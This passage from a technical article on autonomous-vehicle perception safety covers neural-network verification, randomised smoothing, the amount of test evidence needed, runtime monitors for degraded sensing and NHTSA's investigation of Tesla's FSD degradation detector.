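For ε = 0.1 the lower limit is −0.05 and the proof fails, although no attack exists and the actual minimum of *y* is 0.15. The limit combines the lowest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.7, with the highest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.9, and no image can have both values. The proof succeeds if the range of *x*₁ is split in half. Between 0.7 and 0.8, *h*₁ is at least 0.3 and *h*₂ at most 0.2. Between 0.8 and 0.9, *h*₁ is at least 0.4 and *h*₂ at most 0.3. In both halves *y* is at least 0.05, which proves that no attack exists for ε = 0.1.

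The best current verifiers work on the same principle. They track how the neurons depend on the inputs, which gives tighter limits than plain intervals, and they split the problem wherever the limits are still too loose, a method called branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, so verifying a network with many undecided neurons can exceed any time limit.

### A guarantee from random noise

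Randomised smoothing avoids calculating through the network. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this answer can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than a radius *R*:

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

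Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A the probability of the most common class under noise, *p*_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The radius uses the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with colour values from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01:

*R* = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 0.58

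A sticker that covers 100 × 100 pixels can change 30,000 colour values by up to 1 each, so the norm of the change can reach √30,000, or about 173. That is about 300 times the radius of 0.58. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a norm of √3, or about 1.73, which already exceeds the radius. A change with a norm of 0.58, spread evenly over the sticker, would alter each value by only 0.0034, less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

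More computing power would hardly increase the radius. The software has to estimate *p*_A from samples, and even if the model gave the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only 0.95. With the original probabilities, a radius of 173 would require noise with a standard deviation of 74 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would leave nothing of the image. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car relying on it would have to run the model on many noisy copies of every image. At ten images a second and 1,000 copies per image, that is 10,000 runs per second.

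### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition had 24 sets of problems in its regular track, up from 16 in the 2025 competition described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Of the 3,373 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, meaning inputs that violate the property. These are the best results on some of the vision problems:

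| Task | Parameters | What may change | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify 32 × 32 photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | All pixels, slightly | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Classify small photos (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | All pixels, slightly | 139 | 39 | 200 |
| Recognise indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 100 |
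| Estimate the distance to a vehicle in generated images (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | Five inputs to the image generator | 8 | 12 | 21 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. The 68-million-parameter network has only five inputs that can vary. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes images of realistic size, with 150,528 colour values, but in some of its 18 problems only one pixel varies.

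Two of the competition's problem sets come close to a car's perception tasks. One has three traffic sign classifiers that take images of 30 to 64 pixels a side. They have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of which can take only two values. The set's 45 problems use three photographs per network. The other set has a simplified version of the YOLOv2 detector that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one box still finds the same object with enough confidence. This rules out a missed pedestrian but allows any number of false detections. The competition's totals imply that α,β-CROWN solved between 243 and 275 of the 335 problems in these two sets, the VGG-16 set and a set of small vision transformers combined.

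For camera movement, the property is physically meaningful, but the permitted movements, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, are far smaller than those of a vibrating camera mount.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, at a cost in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such classifiers, on 10,000 images each and with up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are the four trained on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. The last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones:

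| Network | ε | Accuracy on clean images | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network is proved robust on a smaller share of images than the standard one but could still be more robust. At 8/255, few images are undecided, but the networks misclassify over 40% of the clean images, an error rate that would fail a pedestrian detector's requirement even without an attack.

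### What a proof adds to the safety argument

If a team proves that no change of up to 2/255 can hide the pedestrian in a given image, even a stronger attack limited to such changes will fail on that image, so nobody has to test it against them again. But the proof covers only that image. The team still has to infer from its sample of images how the model will perform on the road, as it does with ordinary test results.

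The traffic sign networks show how narrow the claim is. One of them recognises 96.5% of German signs but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese signs of the same classes, a drop that proofs for German photographs would not reveal. Small pixel changes also don't match the attacks in the threat model. An attacker with access to the image data can make larger changes, and a sticker can't work without them. For stickers and planted text, the safety case has to rely on physical tests and on the rest of the vehicle, such as a second sensor that the same attacker can't reach.

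The team must also trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including one by α,β-CROWN. Some of these were faulty counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network, but a wrong proof is much harder to notice. SobolBox, for example, can report that a property holds when its search finds no violation, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but not sound. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Using two independently written verifiers would reduce the risk, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

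Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the software in the car. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round, and the order of the calculations can change the result slightly. Near the decision boundary, this small difference can change the model's answer. Manufacturers also often compress a model before installing it, and a proof for the original does not cover the compressed version, which needs its own verification.

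Verification is more useful when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, takes five numbers as input, and three tools solved all 186 of its verification problems. If a car's decision to brake depends on only a few values, such as distance and speed, verifying it is more like verifying ACAS Xu than verifying a camera model. A manufacturer could therefore prove that the car always brakes for a pedestrian who is in its list of detected objects, but would still rely on tests to show that the camera model adds pedestrians to that list.

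## How much test evidence is enough?

A detector that fails one test in 50 has a 13% chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure. A clean record therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. Before testing, the team has to choose that limit and the risk of a wrong pass it will accept. At 95% confidence, a model that is no better than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

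### What a record without failures shows

If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that a clean record leaves open:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a system meets the lane-centring requirement of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a team would need 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or 34,000 years with one car. Demonstrating the EU's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours would take 1,000 taxis about eight years of driving ten hours a day without a death.

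*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the test requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles would be enough. A single death during the test raises the requirement at 95% confidence from 3/*p* to 4.74/*p*, or 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

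A test plan that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good vehicle, but it takes longer. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) develops Bayesian methods for balancing the number of vehicles, the mileage and the number of failures allowed. But all such plans require a product that doesn't change. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that any change to the code invalidates the mileage evidence, so a manufacturer that retrains its detector every month would, strictly speaking, have to restart the test each time.

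### Showing a recall above 0.910

A recall limit needs far fewer trials because it permits far more failures. Take the 0.910 that the York team set for lane markings. A detector that finds 32 out of 32 independent markings has shown it, since 0.91³² is just under 5%. However, a detector with a true recall of 0.93 has only a 10% chance of finding all 32. A practical plan has to allow some misses, and the number of markings then depends on the limit *R*₀ and on the recall *R*₁ that the team expects its detector to have:

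*n* = ((1.645 √(*R*₀(1 − *R*₀)) + 0.842 √(*R*₁(1 − *R*₁))) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀))²

The 1.645 limits a detector that is only at *R*₀ to a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives a detector at *R*₁ an 80% chance.

| True recall of the detector | Independent markings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 4,890 |
| 0.93 | 1,175 |
| 0.95 | 268 |

With 1,175 markings, the detector passes if it misses at most 89. Improving recall from 0.92 to 0.95 reduces the test data needed by more than 90%, so a team whose detector barely meets the limit may find it easier to improve the detector than to prove that it passes.

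### Ten thousand frames that count as 198

The markings in this calculation must be independent, and successive camera frames aren't. If the results of any two frames in a clip of *m* frames have the correlation ρ, the variance of the clip's average is

(σ²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance for a single frame. The second factor, called the design effect, is the number by which the team has to divide its frame count. For 100 clips of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 frames are worth 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198.

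Suppose each frame shows one marking and the detector finds 93% of them. If the team treats the 10,000 frames as independent, the lower 95% limit for the recall is 0.926 and the detector passes. If the team counts them as equivalent to 198 independent markings, the limit is 0.900 and the detector fails. Longer clips hardly help, because 100 clips of 1,000 frames are still equivalent to only about 200 independent markings. To reach the equivalent of 1,175, the team needs about 594 clips of 100 frames.

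The design effect applies to averages. For a claim based on observing no failures, it is safer to count whole clips. A hundred clips without a failure show that fewer than about 3% of such clips contain one.

### Passing by luck

The camera grid has 252 conditions if the team tests each type of fault separately. Suppose a model's recall is exactly at the limit in all of them. The model has a 5% chance of passing each test at the 5% level, so it will pass about 13 of the 252 by chance. If the manufacturer then defines its ODD as the conditions in which the model passed, every condition in the ODD is there by chance.

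The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 252 tests, each one may wrongly pass the model only 0.02% of the time. This raises the requirement from 32 markings without a miss to 91, or from 1,175 markings to about 3,800 per condition.

A manufacturer that makes no claim unless the model passes all 252 tests doesn't need this correction. A model below the limit in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But a good model can also fail some tests by chance. With 1,175 markings per condition, a model with a recall of 0.93 in every condition would fail about 50 of the 252 tests. To give it an 80% chance of passing them all, the team needs about 4,000 independent markings per condition, or about a million in total.

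Repeating a failed test has the same effect as adding conditions. A model that is exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts with fresh data, so the team has to record the failed attempts too.

### When the assumed mix is wrong

A team can estimate overall performance on the road by weighting the result for each condition according to that condition's share of real driving, rather than its share of the test set. The main difficulty is that rare conditions often have few test examples. In *CUBICS*, a YOLOv12 detector found 2,758 of 4,242 people in clear daylight (65%), 218 of 375 on rainy nights (58%) and 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk (23%). The exact 95% interval for the fog result runs from 8% to 45%, and it would be wider still if several of the 22 people appeared in the same image. The overall recall of 65% reflects neither the differences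 between conditions nor this uncertainty. When the researchers combined the separate results, they got the same 65%, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times as high because it included the effects of small samples and uncertainty about how often each condition occurs.

An error in estimating how often each driving condition occurs can matter as much as an error in the tests. Suppose that perception fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours in clear weather and once in 100 hours in dense fog. If fog makes up 0.1% of driving hours, the overall rate is about 2 failures per 100,000 hours. If it makes up 1%, the rate is about 11. A manufacturer that used weather data from an unrepresentative location could therefore misjudge the failure rate by a factor of about five, even if its tests were accurate.

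Wrong condition labels also distort small slices. If 1% of the people in clear daylight were mislabeled as "fog at dawn or dusk", the measured recall in the fog slice would rise from 23% to about 50%.

If the model must meet the limit in every condition, evaluators don't need to know how often each condition occurs, because a weighted average can't be worse than its worst component. But the test frames within each condition still have to resemble those on the road. For example, if the rain frames mostly show drizzle, they don't show whether the model meets the limit in a downpour.

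### A target met in clear weather, tested in rain

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) examines whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it under a triggering condition. Patel and Jung studied lidar detection of cars and limited the share of false detections, which can cause ghost braking.

Their detector combines four PointPillars networks (a common type of lidar model) trained from different random starting points. It reports a car only if at least three networks find it. It then calculates the detection's uncertainty from either how much the networks' boxes disagree or how low the networks' confidence is that an object is there, and rejects any detection above an uncertainty threshold. The target is for false detections to make up at most 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of accepted detections,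 averaged over frames. Patel and Jung set these limits in advance, along with two looser ones, 5% and 10%, used only to explore how the test behaves.

The team first selects a threshold on data from one condition, such as clear weather. The selection procedure keeps the risk of exceeding the limit on the share of false detections in that condition to 5%. The team then applies the same threshold to separate data from another condition, such as rain, and calculates a 95% interval for the share of false detections. If the whole interval is within the limit, the target is applicable in rain. If the whole interval is above the limit, the target is not applicable. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is "not determined".

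Patel and Jung used 3,769 frames from 45 KITTI drives and 6,019 frames from 150 nuScenes scenes of about 20 seconds each, including 24 rainy daytime scenes. They applied thresholds for nearby cars to distant cars, clear-weather thresholds to rain, and KITTI thresholds to nuScenes, then reversed each test. Each dataset had its own trained detector. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data.

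With every frame counted as independent, 168 of 240 outcomes were conclusive. At the 1% limit, one type of threshold selected on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions, and two changes of distance led to failures in some divisions. Rain led to failures only at the looser limits. At the 10% limit, thresholds selected at near distance failed at far distance, and thresholds selected in clear weather failed in rain, each in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two uncertainty measures.

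Only five of the 240 outcomes were conclusive when each recorded sequence counted as one unit, as the dependence between frames requires. All five were favourable and came from nuScenes at the 10% limit. The rule of three explains why so few were conclusive. At the 1% limit, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 sequences without a false detection, and testing it takes another 368 because the test allows only a 2.5% risk of a wrong pass. At 20 seconds each, these 667 sequences amount to less than four hours of recording per condition. Making the sequences independent is the hard part, because scenes cut from one drive share the vehicle, the day and the weather.

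The transferred thresholds that met the 1% target kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. A detector that rejects everything meets any limit on false detections, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects.

The area under the ROC curve, a common summary score, would have hidden the problem in rain. It measures how well the uncertainty separates correct detections from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In rain it rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the share of false detections under the clear-weather threshold for the 10% limit rose from 9% to 17%.

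Patel and Jung list many limitations. They tested one type of network and one class of object, on public data that don't represent any product's ODD. The nuScenes networks had only about half the usual training, and the combined detector found only 40% of the labelled cars. Scenes counted as rainy if the word "rain" appeared in their description, which doesn't distinguish a downpour from a wet road, and these scenes also differed from the others in place and traffic. Some "false" detections may be real cars that nobody had labelled. The study also didn't derive the 1% limit from a hazard. The failures in rain therefore suggest a problem but don't establish one, since they appear only at the looser limits and only if frames count as independent. The shortage of sequences is a firmer result because it follows from the limit and the size of the datasets, so it applies to any detector.

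### Two sensors instead of one

A team that can't collect 300 million trials can try to split the claim into parts that need fewer trials each. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million pedestrians. The team could then test each sensor on 30,000 independent pedestrians instead of testing the pair on 300 million.

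The objection is common-cause failure, in which one cause makes both sensors fail. Fog weakens camera images and lidar returns together, and two models trained on the same labels may both miss a person lying on the road. If just 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss, the pair misses one pedestrian in a million, 100 times the calculated rate. Testing whether the sensors fail independently also takes a lot of data. The team could check whether the lidar detected the pedestrians that the camera missed. If the lidar found all of 300 such pedestrians, the shared fraction would be below about 1%, but at one miss in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes three million pedestrians.

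*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposes assigning all the safety requirements to a simple, conventionally programmed monitor that shuts the system down if the learned software does something unsafe. The monitor is much easier to verify than the learned software. But if it gets its list of objects from the same perception model, it doesn't help when that model misses a pedestrian.

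### Counting what the team already believes

Bayesian methods take into account evidence gathered before a car goes on the road. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state one belief, such as 90% confidence that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. They then assume the least favourable probability distribution that fits this belief, which here puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above the human rate.

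The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe case and need 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test must multiply the odds by 2.11. Over *n* failure-free miles, the odds grow by a factor of *e* to the power *n*(*p* − ε), where *p* is the human failure rate and ε is the much lower rate assumed in the safe case. The test therefore needs 69 million failure-free miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares the same figure with RAND's 275 million, although the assumptions used here are a reconstruction.

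The saving depends entirely on the engineers' prior confidence. At 50%, they need 273 million miles, about the same as RAND's figure, and at 10% they need 477 million. At 95%, no driving is necessary. The engineers would also have to justify being 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which is a much stronger claim than the one they want to test. The advantage largely disappears once deaths occur. The 2020 paper assumed 43 deaths, and every method it compared required a prohibitive number of miles.

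*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the approach could also carry confidence over to a new version of the software, which would ease the problem raised in *Certified Control*. But the team would have to show that the new version is no worse than the old one, and retraining can make a detector worse in one condition even when its average performance improves.

### Making rare events common

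An accelerated test concentrates on situations where failures matter. Suppose someone steps out in front of a car once in every 1,000 hours of driving. The team stages 30,000 such events on a track or in a simulator without a failure, which shows a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per event and so below 10⁻⁷ per hour. At ten events an hour, this takes 3,000 hours instead of 30 million hours of ordinary driving. But if people actually step out once in every 100 hours, the same tests only show a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The calculation also assumes that the staged events resemble real ones and that the team has thought of every kind of dangerous event.

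Koopman and Wagner recommend feeding the software invalid data, such as corrupted lidar recordings, and report that doing so commonly finds defects that extensive field testing had missed. However, these tests can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how often such data would occur on the road.

### Letting customers drive the test miles

RAND's estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years assumes a fleet of 100 cars. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. A monitored rollout starts with few vehicles and adds more as the record grows, so the miles accumulate faster. This assumes that the public can accept the risk in the meantime. After *n* miles without a death, however large *n* is, the rule of three still allows up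 to three expected deaths in the next *n* miles.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance, and that this is still too few to analyse fatal crashes separately. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. In data up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, which implies about three crashes where 50 were expected. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper end is less than a fifth of the 50 crashes expected of human drivers.

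These are the company's own calculations, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. The cities have no significant snow, so the record can't support extending the ODD to winter roads. The record also covers whole vehicles, so it doesn't measure the recall of any one detector, and the software has presumably changed many times over the period. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose own study found 68% fewer crashes, warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

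## Can the vehicle tell when its perception has become unreliable?

A vehicle whose pedestrian detector fails in dense fog can still be safe, provided it recognises the problem in time and slows down, stops or hands over to a driver. A runtime monitor is the component that checks for such problems during driving. With a monitor, engineers can require that in fog either the detector meets its minimum recall or the monitor raises an alarm early enough for a safe response.

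The team needs a separate specification for the alarm that states which conditions the monitor must recognise, how quickly it must recognise them, what the car then does, and how many needless alarms are tolerable. Without a limit on needless alarms, a monitor that sounded constantly would meet the specification.

### How a monitor produces an alarm

SMIRK's check for images that don't resemble the training data is a novelty monitor. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor compares the original *x* with the rebuilt image *x̂* and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold τ:

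‖*x* − *x̂*‖² > τ

The team chooses τ using familiar images. If 1% of them exceed it, a car that takes ten images a second gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring five alarms in a row removes many of these, but some remain because neighbouring images resemble each other. It also delays every justified alarm by 0.4 seconds.

An uncertainty monitor uses the perception model's own output and may raise an alarm when the confidence score is low or when several separately trained networks disagree. If four networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 that a shape is a pedestrian, each is fairly sure, but their average of 0.525 is close to even odds. If all four give 0.1 and the shape is a pedestrian, the monitor raises no alarm. A detector that misses someone entirely also produces no bounding box, so a monitor that only scores boxes cannot flag the miss.

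Comparing sensors can reveal when a perception model has missed an object. If the radar reports an object 60 metres ahead and the camera model reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison doesn't identify which, and radar also picks up echoes from bridges and metal covers, so a car that braked for every disagreement would brake far too often. Sensors that fail for the same reason, such as a camera and a lidar in fog, may both miss the object.

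Plausibility checks flag changes that are physically impossible. A pedestrian who moves three metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart would be travelling at 108 km/h. A lane that narrows from 3.7 to 2.5 metres within one image is equally suspicious. In the Tempe crash, the Uber system's repeated changes of classification could have triggered such a check several seconds before impact. But these checks don't catch a false lane line that stays in the same wrong place.

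### Counting hazards and alarms

Testers should count hazardous episodes rather than images when they evaluate a monitor. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad images in a 20-second episode might still miss the first two seconds, when an alarm matters most.

Suppose 1,000 hours of driving contain 50 episodes in which perception fails dangerously. The monitor raises an alarm in 45 of them, but 15 of those alarms come too late. It also raises 200 alarms when nothing is wrong.

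| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | Episodes with an alarm early enough to respond | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Hazards missed | Episodes with no alarm or a late one | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Needless interventions | Alarms without a dangerous failure | One every five hours |
| Warning time | Time from the alarm to the collision or lane departure that would otherwise follow | Recorded for each episode |

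A tester who ignored warning time would count late alarms as successes and report that the monitor caught 90% of the hazards. An average warning time can also hide many late alarms, because a few very early ones can offset them. Needless interventions also affect safety, for the same reason as ghost braking.

The monitor's misses limit how much it can contribute to the safety argument. If perception fails dangerously once in 100 hours of dense fog and the monitor catches 99% of failures, one failure still goes undetected every 10,000 hours. Reducing that to one in ten million hours requires a monitor that misses only one failure in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 300,000 independent failures with no misses.

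### How much warning is enough at 31 m/s?

The car in the York lane-centring study travels at 31 m/s. Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks its lane and the camera model has lost it. If the driver or the car takes *t* seconds to respond and then brakes at *a*, the car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing by the speed gives the latest moment for the alarm, measured in seconds before the car would reach the obstacle:

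warning time = *t* + *v*/(2*a*)

| Response | *t* | *a* | Distance | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hard stop | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 84 m | 2.7 s |
| Automatic gentle stop | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 136 m | 4.4 s |
| Driver responds in 6 seconds, brakes hard | 6 s | 7 m/s² | 255 m | 8.2 s |
| Driver doesn't respond for 10 seconds, then the car stops gently | 10 s | 4 m/s² | 430 m | 13.9 s |

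The last row follows UN Regulation 157, under which a Level 3 car normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop by itself. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph (about 31 m/s), which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over. These takeovers were not urgent, so people would probably react faster in an emergency.

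Lane centring leaves even less time. The York tracker may extrapolate from earlier markings for at most 0.94 seconds, or 29 metres. If glare suddenly hides the markings, even the fastest driver in that experiment would take over about a second too late. The vehicle therefore needs either another way to hold its lane during the handover, such as a map and a second sensor, or a monitor that detects the glare before the markings disappear.

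In fog, slowing down may be enough. If the detector finds pedestrians reliably only within 50 metres, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time from speeds up to 23 m/s (83 km/h). On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit is 18 m/s. Slowing gently from 31 to 23 m/s, at 2 m/s², takes 4 seconds and 108 metres, so the car needs the alarm before it enters the fog bank.

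### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Some monitors have produced useful warning times in simulation. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues used autoencoders to monitor a simulated car's camera images while they introduced unfamiliar conditions. Their monitor predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds ahead. Because six seconds is the maximum, a designer also needs to know how many warnings came early enough for the car to respond. For example, the car needs at least 4.4 seconds to stop gently from 31 m/s.

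*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) later monitored which parts of the image influenced the driving model, and predicted 98% of failures, up to three seconds ahead. Some failures came from bad weather or light, and others from deliberately weakened driving models. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images has little to detect when a weakened model fails, because the images are ordinary. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) used both kinds of failure and found that disagreement among several networks predicted most of them without any false alarms. All three studies used a simple simulator and models that steer directly from images, so the percentages don't carry over to a pedestrian detector on a motorway.

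Even a perfect novelty monitor can miss most errors. Suppose a model makes 45 errors on 900 familiar images and 40 errors on 100 unfamiliar ones. A monitor that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images detects novelty perfectly, but it catches only 40 of the 85 errors (47%), and 60 of its 100 alarms are needless. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) also found in experiments that very good novelty scores can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores doesn't identify the one that best detects errors.

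More elaborate monitors aren't necessarily better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) compared how well different methods detected a classifier's failures. The simplest method, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, did best overall. A team should at least show that its monitor beats this baseline on the team's own data.

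### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

The US regulator is investigating a monitor of this kind in about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

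NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 over four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA was initially examining whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility.

On 18 March 2026 the agency raised the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this phase, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, and lists six more incidents to examine. It also narrows the alleged defect to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the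 crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That is a weaker claim than preventing three, and it implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

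The nine cases do not show that the updated detector catches a third of hazards, because they are all crashes and leave out every drive on which a warning worked. There may also be cases missing, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that the agency thought could have led to under-reporting.

Press reports disagree about the injuries. A Reuters report in Malay Mail counts two injury crashes besides the fatal one, while Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) counts one injury. Both figures appear in a table in NHTSA's closing summary of the first phase, which the agency published on the same day and under the same title as the opening document. The table lists two injury incidents but only one injured person, plus one fatal incident with one death. NHTSA doesn't explain the mismatch. The second injury incident might be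 the fatal crash, but the 2024 table counted fatal and injury crashes separately. The safest description is one death, one recorded injury, and a second injury crash with no recorded injury to match.

### Tesla's position and the July request

Tesla did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about the upgrade in March. It maintains that FSD drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the removal of radar by saying that vision had become so good that radar only added noise. Even if that is true of finding objects in clear weather, radar could still help to detect that the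 cameras are blind, though it would cause some needless alarms.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several would serve as a template for specifying any perception monitor. Tesla must state how long after an obscurity such as fog or glare comes into view the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all. For two versions of the detector, NHTSA asks for the alarm threshold, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data. It also asks whether changes that reduced needless braking increased missed detections.

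Another question in the letter is why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Drivers may not notice a silent alert until much of the available warning time has passed. The request that attracted the most attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek considers it almost certain that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but its contents are not public and the title alone is not enough to confirm this.

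Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that on 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the reduction of needless braking. After a crash on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active.

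The answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. Unless Tesla or the agency publishes the alarm counts and warning times, outsiders can't calculate how often the detector catches a hazard in time.

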